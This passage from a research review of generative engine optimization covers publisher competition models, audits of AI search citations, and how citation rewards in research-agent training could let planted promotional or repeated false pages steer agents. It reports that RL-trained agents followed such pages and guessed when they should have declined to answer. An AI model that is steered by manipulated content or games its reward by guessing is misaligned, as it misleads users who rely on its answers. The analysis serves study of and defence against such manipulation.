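| Pages rewritten | Share of each rewritten page | Share of each unedited page |
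|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | – |

The first publisher to rewrite gains about seven points, roughly the gain from adding quotations in the 2023 experiment. Once all five have rewritten, each is back at 20% and also has to pay an agency. But no publisher can safely opt out, because the last holdout has only 14.3% and can get back to 20% by rewriting too. Readers may still benefit if the rewrites make the pages more informative, but these shares don't measure that benefit.

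Puerto and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the number of optimized products from one to ten. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain fell towards zero as the rest joined. That end point was almost inevitable, since ten products can't all move up a list of ten. But the decline was steady, so a method lost value well before everyone had adopted it.

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at the bank Capital One. They took the 1,000 test queries from the 2023 benchmark and varied how many of a page's four rivals were optimized, from none to all four. They added quotations to some rivals, rewrote some to follow AutoGEO's rules, and applied random combinations of 15 editing methods to others. They used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite the pages and write the answers.

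Measured by position-adjusted word count, an unedited page accounted for 20.0% of the answer when no rival had optimized, but averaged 18.0% across the five levels of competition. Adding quotations raised that average to 19.6%, still below the page's share when nobody had optimized. When all four rivals had optimized, pages edited with a single method ended up below 20.0%. Competition had less effect when Llama 3.3 wrote the answers, with the unedited page averaging 19.2%, compared with 20.2% when no rival had optimized.

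The researchers also trained a small model to read all five pages and choose a combination of edits that would make one page stand out. The edited page averaged a 29.9% share of visibility, and lost only 11.4% of its visibility as the number of optimized rivals rose from none to four. But none of those rivals used the same model, and if all five pages did, their shares would still add up to 100%.

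The program's edits also moved the answers further from the original pages. Faithfulness, as rated by a language model, fell from 8.3 to 4.9, the lowest score among the methods compared. A true addition lowers this rating as much as an invented one, so the rating doesn't show how many of the new claims were false. The researchers told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, but they didn't check whether the additions were true.

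Similar competition can happen in search rankings. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) had small language models compete in repeated ranking contests. Every player began with the same page, edited it each round and saw only the resulting order. The researchers trained an agent on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked versions, and it consistently beat rivals that had instructions but no such training. If publishers start using agents like this, a page could lose its place in retrieval even if its own text stays the same.

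### Whether rivals could hold back

If publishers all put effort into optimising their pages and none gains an advantage, they might do better to leave their pages alone. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) works out when such restraint could last. Hu studies manipulation, meaning content designed to make a language model favour a product unfairly, and models the contest as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

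Two identical sellers share a market worth 1 in each round. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. A seller who succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market worth only β, because the answers are worse and users trust them less. The last column uses invented values: p = 0.8, c = 0.01 and β = 0.4.

| What happens | Seller's payoff in one round | Example |
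|---|---|---|
| Neither manipulates | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Only this seller manipulates | 1/2 + p/2 − c | 0.89 |
| Only the rival manipulates | (1 − p)/2 | 0.10 |
| Both manipulate | 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.30 |

In a single round, manipulating pays whatever the rival does. In a repeated game, a rival can respond by manipulating in every later round, so a seller has to weigh a gain of 0.39 now against a loss of about 0.20 in each round after that. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Both sellers hold back if:

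δ ≥ (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β)p²)

In the example, the threshold is 0.66. Raising the cost of manipulation lowers it, which makes restraint easier.

Making manipulation less likely to succeed can lead more sellers to try it. If a defence halves p to 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.77, and sellers with a δ of 0.7 who used to hold back will now manipulate. The defence halves the temptation, from 0.39 to 0.19, but it reduces the punishment by a larger proportion, from 0.20 to about 0.06 a round, because two attacks rarely succeed together. Hu finds that the direction of the effect depends on the other values, so a weak defence can increase manipulation but won't always do so.

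*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) provides some experimental support for the shrinking market. It reports that sellers had an incentive to manipulate search results individually, but pushed all their products down when they did it together. Plugins, add-on tools that a model can choose to use, also lost traffic when several competed this way.

Hu's basic model makes restraint look easier than it is. After every round, each of the two sellers sees exactly what the other did, whereas real publishers see only rankings, citations and traffic. Hu acknowledges this and expects noisier signals to make cooperation harder. A web search also involves many more than two competitors, some of whom may not know the others exist.

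Honest edits fit the model less well because they don't necessarily make answers worse. If a rewrite has no effect on answer quality, β is 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − 2c/p, or 0.975 with the original example values. The only punishment left is the cost of everyone's rewriting, so sellers have very little reason to give up cheap, harmless edits.

### Editing without end

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, drop the threat of punishment and ask whether competing publishers would ever stop editing. Each publisher makes any change that improves its own payoff, which is its share of attribution minus a cost for moving away from its original page. The shares add up to 1, so the publishers' combined payoff is:

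1 − the total cost of their edits

As a group, they would do best by never editing at all.

If the engine credits only the page closest to its answer, some of these games have no stable outcome. A publisher that narrowly loses has a reason to edit a little more, while one that is comfortably ahead has a reason to move back towards its original text. Editing may also never settle when the engine retrieves a few pages and writes its answer from them, as commercial engines do. In the researchers' simulations, editing usually settled when credit was divided more smoothly, but this isn't guaranteed. Some stable rules also left publishers and readers worse off than unstable ones did.

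The proofs by Dekel and colleagues assume a very simple engine, in which each page is a point in space and each answer is an average of the nearest pages and the answer the model would have given without them. Real language models don't average pages this way, so the results show only that endless editing is possible.

In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026), AutoGEO, which Xiong also worked on, repeatedly rewrote a seller's pages over five rounds of shopping questions. To counter this, the engine warned its language model about manipulation. The pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both their quality and the usefulness of the answers fell below the levels seen without any rewriting.

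Their mathematical model suggests one reason why the engine might tolerate this. If good pages also use the most citation-seeking tricks, penalizing the tricks removes useful pages from the answers. When quality and trick use are linked closely enough, the engine does best by not penalizing the tricks. The result relies on a local approximation in which each page has one number for quality and another for manipulation.

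Xu and colleagues propose that the engine also reward rewrites that make facts from the original page easier to see. The gardener would get credit for moving the dandelion count to the top, but not for adding a made-up university trial. In their tests, this method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 points on a combined score for defence and usefulness. But it compares a rewrite only with the earlier version of the same page, so it could also reward highlighting a false claim that was there from the start.

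## What deployed AI search engines cite, and whether citations bring visitors

Most of the evidence on GEO comes from set-ups in which researchers chose the pages, the model or the search engine. Audits instead ask questions of products that people already use and record what the answers cite. They can't show why an engine picked a page, because researchers don't control what else it found. The products also change so often that each result applies to a particular product on a particular date.

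### From ChatGPT's searches to its citations

Jiang and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit of ChatGPT's website. Between 29 March and 29 July 2026, they asked 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each with two quick settings, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant.

GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1.45 search queries per question, and GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1.06. In the runs where the researchers could see the queries, neither model searched for the user's question word for word. So if the gardener checks where the page ranks by typing a reader's question into a search engine, that search probably differs from the ones ChatGPT runs.

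The rewritten query can also favour a brand. Rijo reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations from July 2026. In 21 of them, the first search named a brand that the user hadn't typed. Brands named in ChatGPT's queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is small, and being named in the search may not be what put a brand in the answer. A model that was already likely to recommend a brand could also be more likely to search for it.

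When each question was repeated 20 times, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. About 45% of them appeared in only one run, and 8% appeared in 14 or more. Pages retrieved more often were more likely to be cited. When a cited page was compared with an uncited one, the cited page had been retrieved more often about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For whole websites, the figure was 71%. This doesn't show that extra retrievals cause citations, because a page that fits the question well may be both easier to find and more useful to cite.

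Cited pages also tended to have longer snippets. About 17% of their snippets had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% for uncited pages. This fits the experiments in which models preferred text that answered the question directly, although snippet length also depends on the type of site. Publication date made no clear difference, though it did in the Sprinklr experiment, where the pages differed only in date.

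Jiang and colleagues counted six to seven citations per answer, including supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a citation, even if the reader never sees them separately. Mohanadasan counted 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages as cited, or about 4 per conversation.

Monitoring ChatGPT through OpenAI's API misses most of the citations on ChatGPT's website. GPT-5.5's citations through the API included only 13% of the pages that the website cited, and 24% of the sites. Of the pages cited through the API, the website cited only 23%. Monitoring the website directly can also give misleading results, because ChatGPT may silently switch to a fallback model, as it did in two of the researchers' sessions after 14 and 16 runs.

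### How far citations follow Google's rankings

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent 4,706 queries to Google and five generative systems in September 2025. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

Google's own products also disagree with each other. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025 and compared Google's ordinary first page, the AI Overview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity:

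J(A, B) = pages in both lists ÷ distinct pages in either list

The average similarity between AI Overviews and the ordinary results was 0.18, about the same as two lists of ten pages with three in common (3 shared pages out of 17 distinct ones). Between AI Overviews and Gemini it was 0.11, equivalent to two pages in common. A publisher who does well in one of Google's AI products can't assume much about the other.

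For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. Of the domains cited, 29.8% didn't appear on the first page of results, compared with 53% in Kirsten and colleagues' study. But Xu and colleagues counted every link on that page, about 32 per search instead of ten, so a domain had more chances to appear. Their searches were also unusual, as just over half were about sport.

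Outside Google, the overlap seems even lower. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a vendor's study of 15,000 prompts, where 12% of the pages cited by ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity ranked in Google's top ten for the same prompt. The figure was 28.6% for Perplexity and about 8% for the others. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared four AI systems with Google on 1,000 questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", and found that GPT-4o had the least in common with Google.

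Search rankings may still matter, because these audits compare citations with Google's results for the reader's own wording, and the engines also search for other things. The gardener's page might rank fortieth for "how to fix a lawn full of weeds" and second for "remove weeds without chemicals". Ordinary search engines also differ a good deal from one another. Grossman and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to top results and found less overlap between Google and Bing than between Google's ordinary results and either of its AI products.

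### The same question, asked again

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, tested how long citations last. Every day from 24 January to 20 March 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 32 German-language questions about phone plans, property sales, running shoes and laptops. The average similarity between one day's cited sources and the next day's was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject.

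A similarity of 0.35 means that about half of the sources change overnight, not about 65% as the researchers conclude. For example, two lists of ten pages with five in common have a similarity of 0.33. The last column below converts each average in this way, assuming that both lists have ten pages.

| Product | Time between runs | Jaccard similarity | Pages in common, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
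| Google's ordinary results | None | 0.78 | 9 |
| AI Overviews | None | 0.66 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (API) | None | 0.46 | 6 |
| Gemini | Up to a day | 0.51 | 7 |
| Google AI Mode | Up to a day | 0.32 | 5 |
| Perplexity | Up to a day | 0.28 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | Up to a day | 0.23 | 4 |
| Google's ordinary results | About two months | 0.45 | 6 |
| AI Overviews | About two months | 0.18 | 3 |

Grossman and colleagues ran the simultaneous tests on a sample of 100 queries. Schulte and colleagues repeated their questions up to ten times within a day or so in March 2026, and Kirsten and colleagues repeated theirs after two months in 2025. The three studies used different questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

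Repeated answers varied about as much within a day as between consecutive days, so most of the instability seems to come from the engines' own randomness, not from changes on the web. Brand names were usually more stable than sources. Their day-to-day similarity was 0.45 to 0.59, so an engine often names the same phone company while linking to different pages about it. Some questions returned nearly the same sources every time, while others almost never did.

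Small changes to a query's wording can have a large effect on the results. Grossman and colleagues made edits such as turning "what is" into "what's" or adding a question mark. On their rank-weighted measure, the overlap for AI Overviews fell from 0.69 between two runs of an identical query to 0.49 when the query was edited. For ordinary search results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

Sometimes the answer itself changes. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, and 9% to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes, depending on the engine. In AI Overviews, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes in five minutes.

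Comparisons between companies are unstable too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) gives the example of a report that gives one domain 12% of citations and another 8% after a single batch of questions. The order could easily reverse in the next batch. Schulte and colleagues recommend averaging over two to four weeks when tracking individual brands.

### Answers with no citations

In Schulte and colleagues' repeated runs, ChatGPT cited nothing in 57.8% of its answers. Martinez's survey reports this as the share of runs without a search, but Schulte's team counted citations and inferred that no search had run, which is probably right for many of the answers. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) is more careful about a similar result. In its May 2026 test, a ChatGPT model with web search was asked 16 questions ten times each, and four of the questions never produced a citation.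 The paper notes that a search may have run unseen, or returned information that the answer didn't credit.

Schulte and colleagues excluded answers without citations when they compared sources, which is reasonable because two empty lists can't be usefully compared. A marketer's dashboard that excludes them overstates how often people see a site and can also show the wrong trend. Suppose a tool collects 1,000 ChatGPT answers a month about a client's products. The numbers below are invented, except for the first month's share of answers with citations, which matches the audit.

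| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers with any citation | 422 | 300 |
| Answers citing the client | 127 | 99 |
| Dashboard's citation rate | 30% | 33% |
| Citation rate across all answers | 12.7% | 9.9% |

The client appears in 28 fewer answers because ChatGPT cited sources less often, but the dashboard shows a gain of three points, and the agency may well take credit for it. The same error distorts comparisons between engines. A site cited in 20% of all answers on an engine that always cites something would look weaker than this client does on ChatGPT, even though readers would see that site more often.

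Dropping answers without citations also hides recommendations, since those answers can still name a brand. A dashboard needs to report how many answers had no citations and count the brand mentions in them.

### Which kinds of site the engines favour

The usual argument for buying press coverage rests on a comparison in *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025). Chen, Wang and colleagues put the same product questions to Google and to a version of GPT with web access. In the US, 81.9% of the AI system's sources were "earned" media (publishers and independent reviewers) and 18.1% were brands' own sites. Google's results were 45.1% earned media, 39.5% brands' own sites and 15.4% social media.

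The pattern doesn't hold for every engine. In Kirsten and colleagues' broader mix of questions, the GPT models relied heavily on corporate sites and encyclopedias. In Xu and colleagues' audit, AI Overviews cited YouTube most often, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and *USA Today*. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram together received almost 13% of all citations. Answers to product questions tend to draw on blogs and "best of" lists.

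Google's AI Overviews and Gemini cite YouTube more often than Google's ordinary results do, and government and educational sites less often, according to Grossman and colleagues. AI Overviews also cite pages on google.com more often. Both products are somewhat more likely to cite little-known sites. The 1,000 most popular domains supplied the top source for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, but only 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Across all the sources in AI Overviews, though, the share from these domains differed from ordinary search by only about one percentage point.

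Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini can use a site. Google says this block doesn't affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews also cited sites that use the block less often than ordinary search listed them. The researchers controlled for a site's popularity and subject, but another trait these sites share could still explain the difference.

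AI search engines also cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages, with the highest share on environmental questions. This figure depends on a single detector, which will miss some AI-generated pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones. It also doesn't show that the flagged pages are inaccurate or that engines prefer them. Showing a preference would require knowing how common AI-generated pages are among those the engines could have cited.

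The evidence on how reliable the cited sources are is mixed. Xu and colleagues scored domains from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. AI Overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the same results pages. But only 60% of the cited sources and 49% of the other links had a score, and the unrated ones were mostly social platforms and company sites. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues used a different set of ratings and found that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini.

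### Whether the cited pages support the answers

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Given the engines tested, its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Oddly, the answers people rated as more helpful tended to have worse citations, probably because engines that copied closely from their sources produced answers that were easy to support but less useful to read.

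Xu and colleagues' results for AI Overviews in 2026 look much better. They had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% didn't appear in the pages, such as a statement that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival. The pages contradicted 2.7%, including a claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they checked.

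The 11% of claims without proper support isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while the earlier audit checked the citations attached to each sentence. The link beside a claim could therefore fail to support it more than 11% of the time. The 11% could also be too high, because the researchers couldn't check most social media pages, and a YouTube video might have supported some of the claims they counted as lacking support.

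A stricter test gave much worse results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared each statement in 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions with the text it directly cited. After correcting for errors by the automated checker, the study estimated that 56.7% of the statements it could score were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). It could score only about half of all statements, and another 21% made a factual claim with no citation. The stricter matching probably explains a good part of the gap, though medicine may also be harder to summarise than sport.

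Xu and colleagues found little connection between how credible an AI Overview's sources were and how faithfully it reported them. An overview can also be faithful to a source and still be wrong. Hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that declared Paul the winner. The claim appeared in one of the several pages it cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

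### Whether citations bring visitors

In Grossman and colleagues' audit, AI Overviews cited about nine sources on average but displayed only three unless the reader opened the full list or clicked a link icon. Few readers will see a site listed seventh, although the site's dashboard will still count the citation.

The best evidence on clicks comes from two studies that Xu and colleagues summarise. In a randomized field experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. People who saw the overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Wikipedia is one of the sites that AI Overviews cite most, so frequent citation doesn't seem to have made up for the lost clicks.

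A cited page is more likely to gain visits overall if it had few clicks to lose. Suppose the gardener's page used to get 50 visits from every 1,000 searches. If an AI Overview cuts that by 38%, 31 remain, and a citation has to bring in 19 visits to make up the loss. A page that was never on the first page of results had almost no visits to lose, so two or three from a citation would be a gain. Small sites with good answers could therefore benefit from a change that hurts established publishers.

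Publishers' reports fit this, though they are weaker evidence. In a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, premium publishers reported a median 10% fall in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Twice as many reported a fall as a rise. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its ad revenue. Other changes in search or in readers' habits could have contributed to both declines. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, so many cited sites lose money when readers don't click.

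These studies measure what happens when Google adds an AI answer to its results page, but not how many visitors a site gains when its share of the citations goes up, which is what agencies are selling. To measure that, a site could optimize a random half of its pages and compare visits from AI engines to the two halves over several months. Growth in chatbot use would raise visits to both halves alike, so it wouldn't distort the comparison.

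## How research agents are rewarded for citations, and what the reward leaves out

Training may partly explain why a model cites one page and not another. Some developers train deep research agents with a citation-support reward, a score for whether the cited text backs the claim. If the reward doesn't account for who published the text, it might teach agents to rely on self-serving pages, like the weedkiller manufacturer's. That would make the agents more steerable, meaning outsiders could shift their answers in a chosen direction by publishing content.

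The rewards described below belong to small, openly published agents. Commercial agents may use different ones.

### Training on graded reports

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Grading is simple for arithmetic, where a program can check the answer. A research report has no single right answer, so developers have another language model, called the judge, grade it against a rubric, which lists what a good report on that question should contain.

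Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open research agent this way. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and had it imitate about 16,000 example research sessions, many of them written by GPT-5. They then gave it about 9,000 questions, some of which came from real users of AI search. For each question, the training follows the same steps:

1. The agent researches the question several times and writes a report each time.
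2. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every rubric item.
3. A program combines these scores with smaller rewards for formatting, searching and citations.
4. An algorithm called GRPO makes the choices behind above-average reports more likely and those behind below-average reports less likely.

In its standard form, GRPO calculates how far to push towards or away from a report like this:

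advantage = (report's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

A report's advantage therefore depends only on how it compares with the agent's other reports on the same question.

Another model, GPT-4.1, writes the rubrics. Before training, it reads web search results for each question and lists what a good report should contain. During training, it compares the agent's reports and adds items that separate the better ones from the worse ones. Some of these items can penalise behaviour such as copying retrieved text word for word, which can raise the agent's citation score.

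### DR Tulu's citation reward

To calculate the citation reward, DR Tulu's training program first splits the report into claims and notes which sources the agent cited for each. It then makes three checks:

- **Validity** is the share of the report's citations that point to text the agent really retrieved. A report with no citations gets 0.
- **Recall** (r) is how well the cited text supports a claim. The judge reads all the passages cited for the claim together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needed one and 1 if it didn't.
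- **Precision** (p) is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. Claims without citations get 1.

Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, or 0 if both are 0:

f = 2rp ÷ (r + p)

The program averages f over all the claims and combines it with validity:

citation reward = 0.6 × average f + 0.4 × validity

| Type of claim | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
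| The cited text fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The cited text partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The cited text is relevant but doesn't support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It needs a citation and has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is a transition that needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A report with one claim of each type and no invented sources would average 0.53 and receive a citation reward of 0.72. The calculation does not depend on who published a source, what they know or what they stand to gain.

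Training of this kind improves citations. On a benchmark of scientific questions, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% before reinforcement learning to 88.6% afterwards, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 73.7%. The rubric rewards also changed the agent during this training, so the citation reward may not account for all of the improvement.

Ignoring reliability probably does little harm on that benchmark, because DR Tulu used its academic paper search tool 90% of the time. On a benchmark with more general questions, it used web search and browsing about 55% of the time, so it had more chances to find pages where a company praises itself.

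### DeepRubric and Dr.Credit

Two later agents, also built on Qwen3-8B, use versions of this reward. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, start from a collection of evidence and write each question and its rubric together, so that the rubric asks only for things the evidence can settle. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, train on those questions and also reward individual steps of the research. Both papers give the weight of each part of the reward for a finished report:

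| Part of the reward | DeepRubric | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Citations | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Formatting | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Searching | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Report length | – | 0.05 |

DeepRubric's citation judge receives the question, the claim and the cited text, but no separate information about the publisher. Its instructions describe a claim as fully supported when the statement and the source are "almost identical". This favours repeating a source over drawing a conclusion from it.

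DeepRubric also gives a small bonus for citing up to six different sources. If the citations are otherwise perfect, citing six sources instead of one raises the citation reward by about 0.07. Six company blogs making the same claim would earn as much as six independent tests.

Dr.Credit's citation reward gives 0.4 of the weight to validity and 0.6 to support. The support score is the harmonic mean of how well a claim's sources support it together and the fraction of them that support it individually. If the judge is strict about individual support, a comparison that takes one fact from each of two pages could score lower than a claim taken entirely from one page.

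Neither formula has a term for source reliability, though Dr.Credit did ask for "authoritative evidence" in the prompt it used to produce example research sessions. The agent may have learned some good sourcing habits by imitating those examples, but the later reinforcement learning didn't reward them directly.

Dr.Credit's rewards for individual steps relate more directly to which pages an agent chooses. When the agent opens a page, a judge gives the agent 0, 0.2 or 0.5 for each rubric item, depending on how much new support the page adds. The agent also earns credit for searches that find pages that turn out to be useful. With these rewards, it averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 when it was rewarded only for its finished reports.

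Under this scheme, a tenth copy of a company's claim should earn nothing because it adds no new support, but an independent test that only confirms the claim may earn nothing either. The agent also learned to finish sooner, with the average number of interaction turns falling from 13.2 early in training to 7.8 near the end. That saves money but leaves fewer chances to find conflicting sources.

### An insurer's page against an independent test

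Suppose a reader asks for the best home insurer. An insurer called X has published a list of the best insurers and put itself first. An independent organisation has tested 12 insurers and found X the cheapest but the second slowest to pay claims. Here is how DR Tulu's formula would score four possible sentences, if each were the only claim in a report:

| Sentence | Source | Support | f | Citation reward |
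|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is the best home insurer. | X's page | Full | 1 | 1.00 |
| X is cheap but slow to pay, so it suits people with savings to cover repairs. | Independent test | Partial | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| X ranks itself as the best home insurer. | X's page | Full | 1 | 1.00 |
| In a test of 12 insurers, X was the cheapest and the second slowest to pay. | Independent test | Full | 1 | 1.00 |

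The second sentence gives the reader the most useful advice, but it scores lowest because the test did not cover who should choose X. The boast scores 0.20 higher, which would add 0.04 to DeepRubric's total reward.

In a longer report, where the boast or the comparison was one of 20 claims, the citation reward would differ by only 0.01 and DeepRubric's total by 0.002. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a tiny difference can matter. If four of eight otherwise equal reports contained the boast and the other four the comparison, their advantages would be about +1 and −1 whether the rewards differed by 0.04 or 0.002. Real reports differ in many other ways, so any push towards the boast would appear only as an average over many questions.

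The rubric could easily reverse the order. DeepRubric's rubrics average seven items. If the items have equal weights and one requires results from independent tests, a report that fully meets it gains about 0.07 over one that ignores it, which is more than even the 0.04 from the one-sentence report. An item about how quickly insurers pay would also favour the comparison, while one that requires a single clear recommendation might favour the boast.

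A promotional page could also influence the rubric. DR Tulu's rubric writer reads web search results, so if X's page ranks well, a rubric item might require the report to name X as a leading insurer. About 56% of the items written before training state a specific fact. Shao and colleagues had a model with web search check these facts, and it gave them a factuality score of 0.97. But they instructed it not to lower the score for claims it couldn't verify, which may well include "X is the best insurer."

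The last two sentences in the table complicate the case against the reward. An agent can get full marks by saying whose opinion it is reporting, or by reporting only what the test found. A citation-support reward could therefore train an agent to match its claims more carefully to its evidence, but it gives the same score for repeating the boast.

### From the reward to steerability

The argument that this reward makes agents steerable has three steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

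| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The reward favours claims that one passage fully backs | Partly by definition, partly measured |
| Training shifts the agent towards pages with such passages | Inferred |
| Publishers can supply those pages | Partly measured |

The formulas score full support higher than partial support, and citation scores rose during training. A single passage is the easiest way to earn full marks, but a claim that combines several sources can also earn them, because DR Tulu's judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together.

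The middle step is the weakest. An agent can raise its citation score by finding pages that state its claims outright or by narrowing its claims to fit the pages it already has. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the kinds of sources an agent cites before and after training. DeepRubric's agent probably had little opportunity to learn a preference for company pages, since it trained only on Wikipedia and academic papers. But it didn't learn to distrust them either, and it was then tested using Google Search.

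Publishers can write passages that state a claim plainly, and adding such a sentence helped in experiments that always included the page in the context. Getting an engine to retrieve the page is harder. An experiment with manipulated pages can show whether they steer an agent, but it can't show whether the citation reward is responsible unless it also compares different kinds of training.

For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one with the citation reward and one without. They would then add the same promotional pages to both agents' search results and count how often each agent followed them. A recent study made a similar comparison for a different reward, given only when the final answer is correct.

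### How trained agents respond to repeated claims

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested search agents on questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each question had a known passage, which they call the primary evidence, that stated the answer. They kept this passage in the collection and added one, three or eight short, differently worded passages that stated a plausible wrong answer without supporting it.

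The agents could make up to four searches and saw three passages each time. For questions that an agent had answered correctly without the false copies, the researchers counted how often it switched to the wrong answer when the copies were present. In a separate test, they removed the primary evidence, so that the right response was to decline to answer, and counted how often the agent did so.

| Model | Switched, 1 copy | Switched, 3 copies | Switched, 8 copies | Declined when evidence was missing |
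|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on correct answers | 35.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with EchoSpec | 14.3% | 23.9% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 37.3% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on correct answers | 33.8% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with EchoSpec | 11.1% | 24.1% | 30.6% | 52.5% |

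The results from Yang and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to follow repeated claims. Training on correct answers made Qwen worse with eight copies of a claim, but slightly better with one. It made Llama better at all three levels of repetition, although the researchers trained Llama only once.

They also tested seven agents that other teams had trained and released. With eight copies, six of the seven switched more often than the original Qwen model, but with one copy, two of them switched less often. Small differences mean little because the original Qwen model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly to begin with, and each agent's percentage covers a different set of questions.

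The loss of abstention is much clearer for Qwen, which declined to answer 49.2% of the time before training and 1.4% afterwards. The reward is 0 for either a wrong answer or declining, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. Llama rarely declined even before training, so its rate could not fall much.

The agents went wrong mainly because they never saw the primary evidence. With eight false copies present, they gave the false answer 25–34% of the time when they retrieved that evidence and 70–85% when they didn't. The false copies filled the top search results, and agents tended to stop searching once a passage stated an answer. One trained agent, Search-R1, averaged 2.49 searches normally and 1.89 with eight false copies. Eight copies of the true answer reduced its searching by almost the same amount, so it seems to have searched less because it had found an answer, whether or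 not that answer was true.

A citation-support reward might make this worse. Each false copy explicitly states the wrong answer, so a judge that checks only support would probably give full marks to a report that cites it. Training on correct answers at least withholds the reward when the agent repeats a falsehood. However, DR Tulu and DeepRubric also reward agents for searching, which may discourage them from stopping at the first answer they find.

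### Teaching an agent to keep looking

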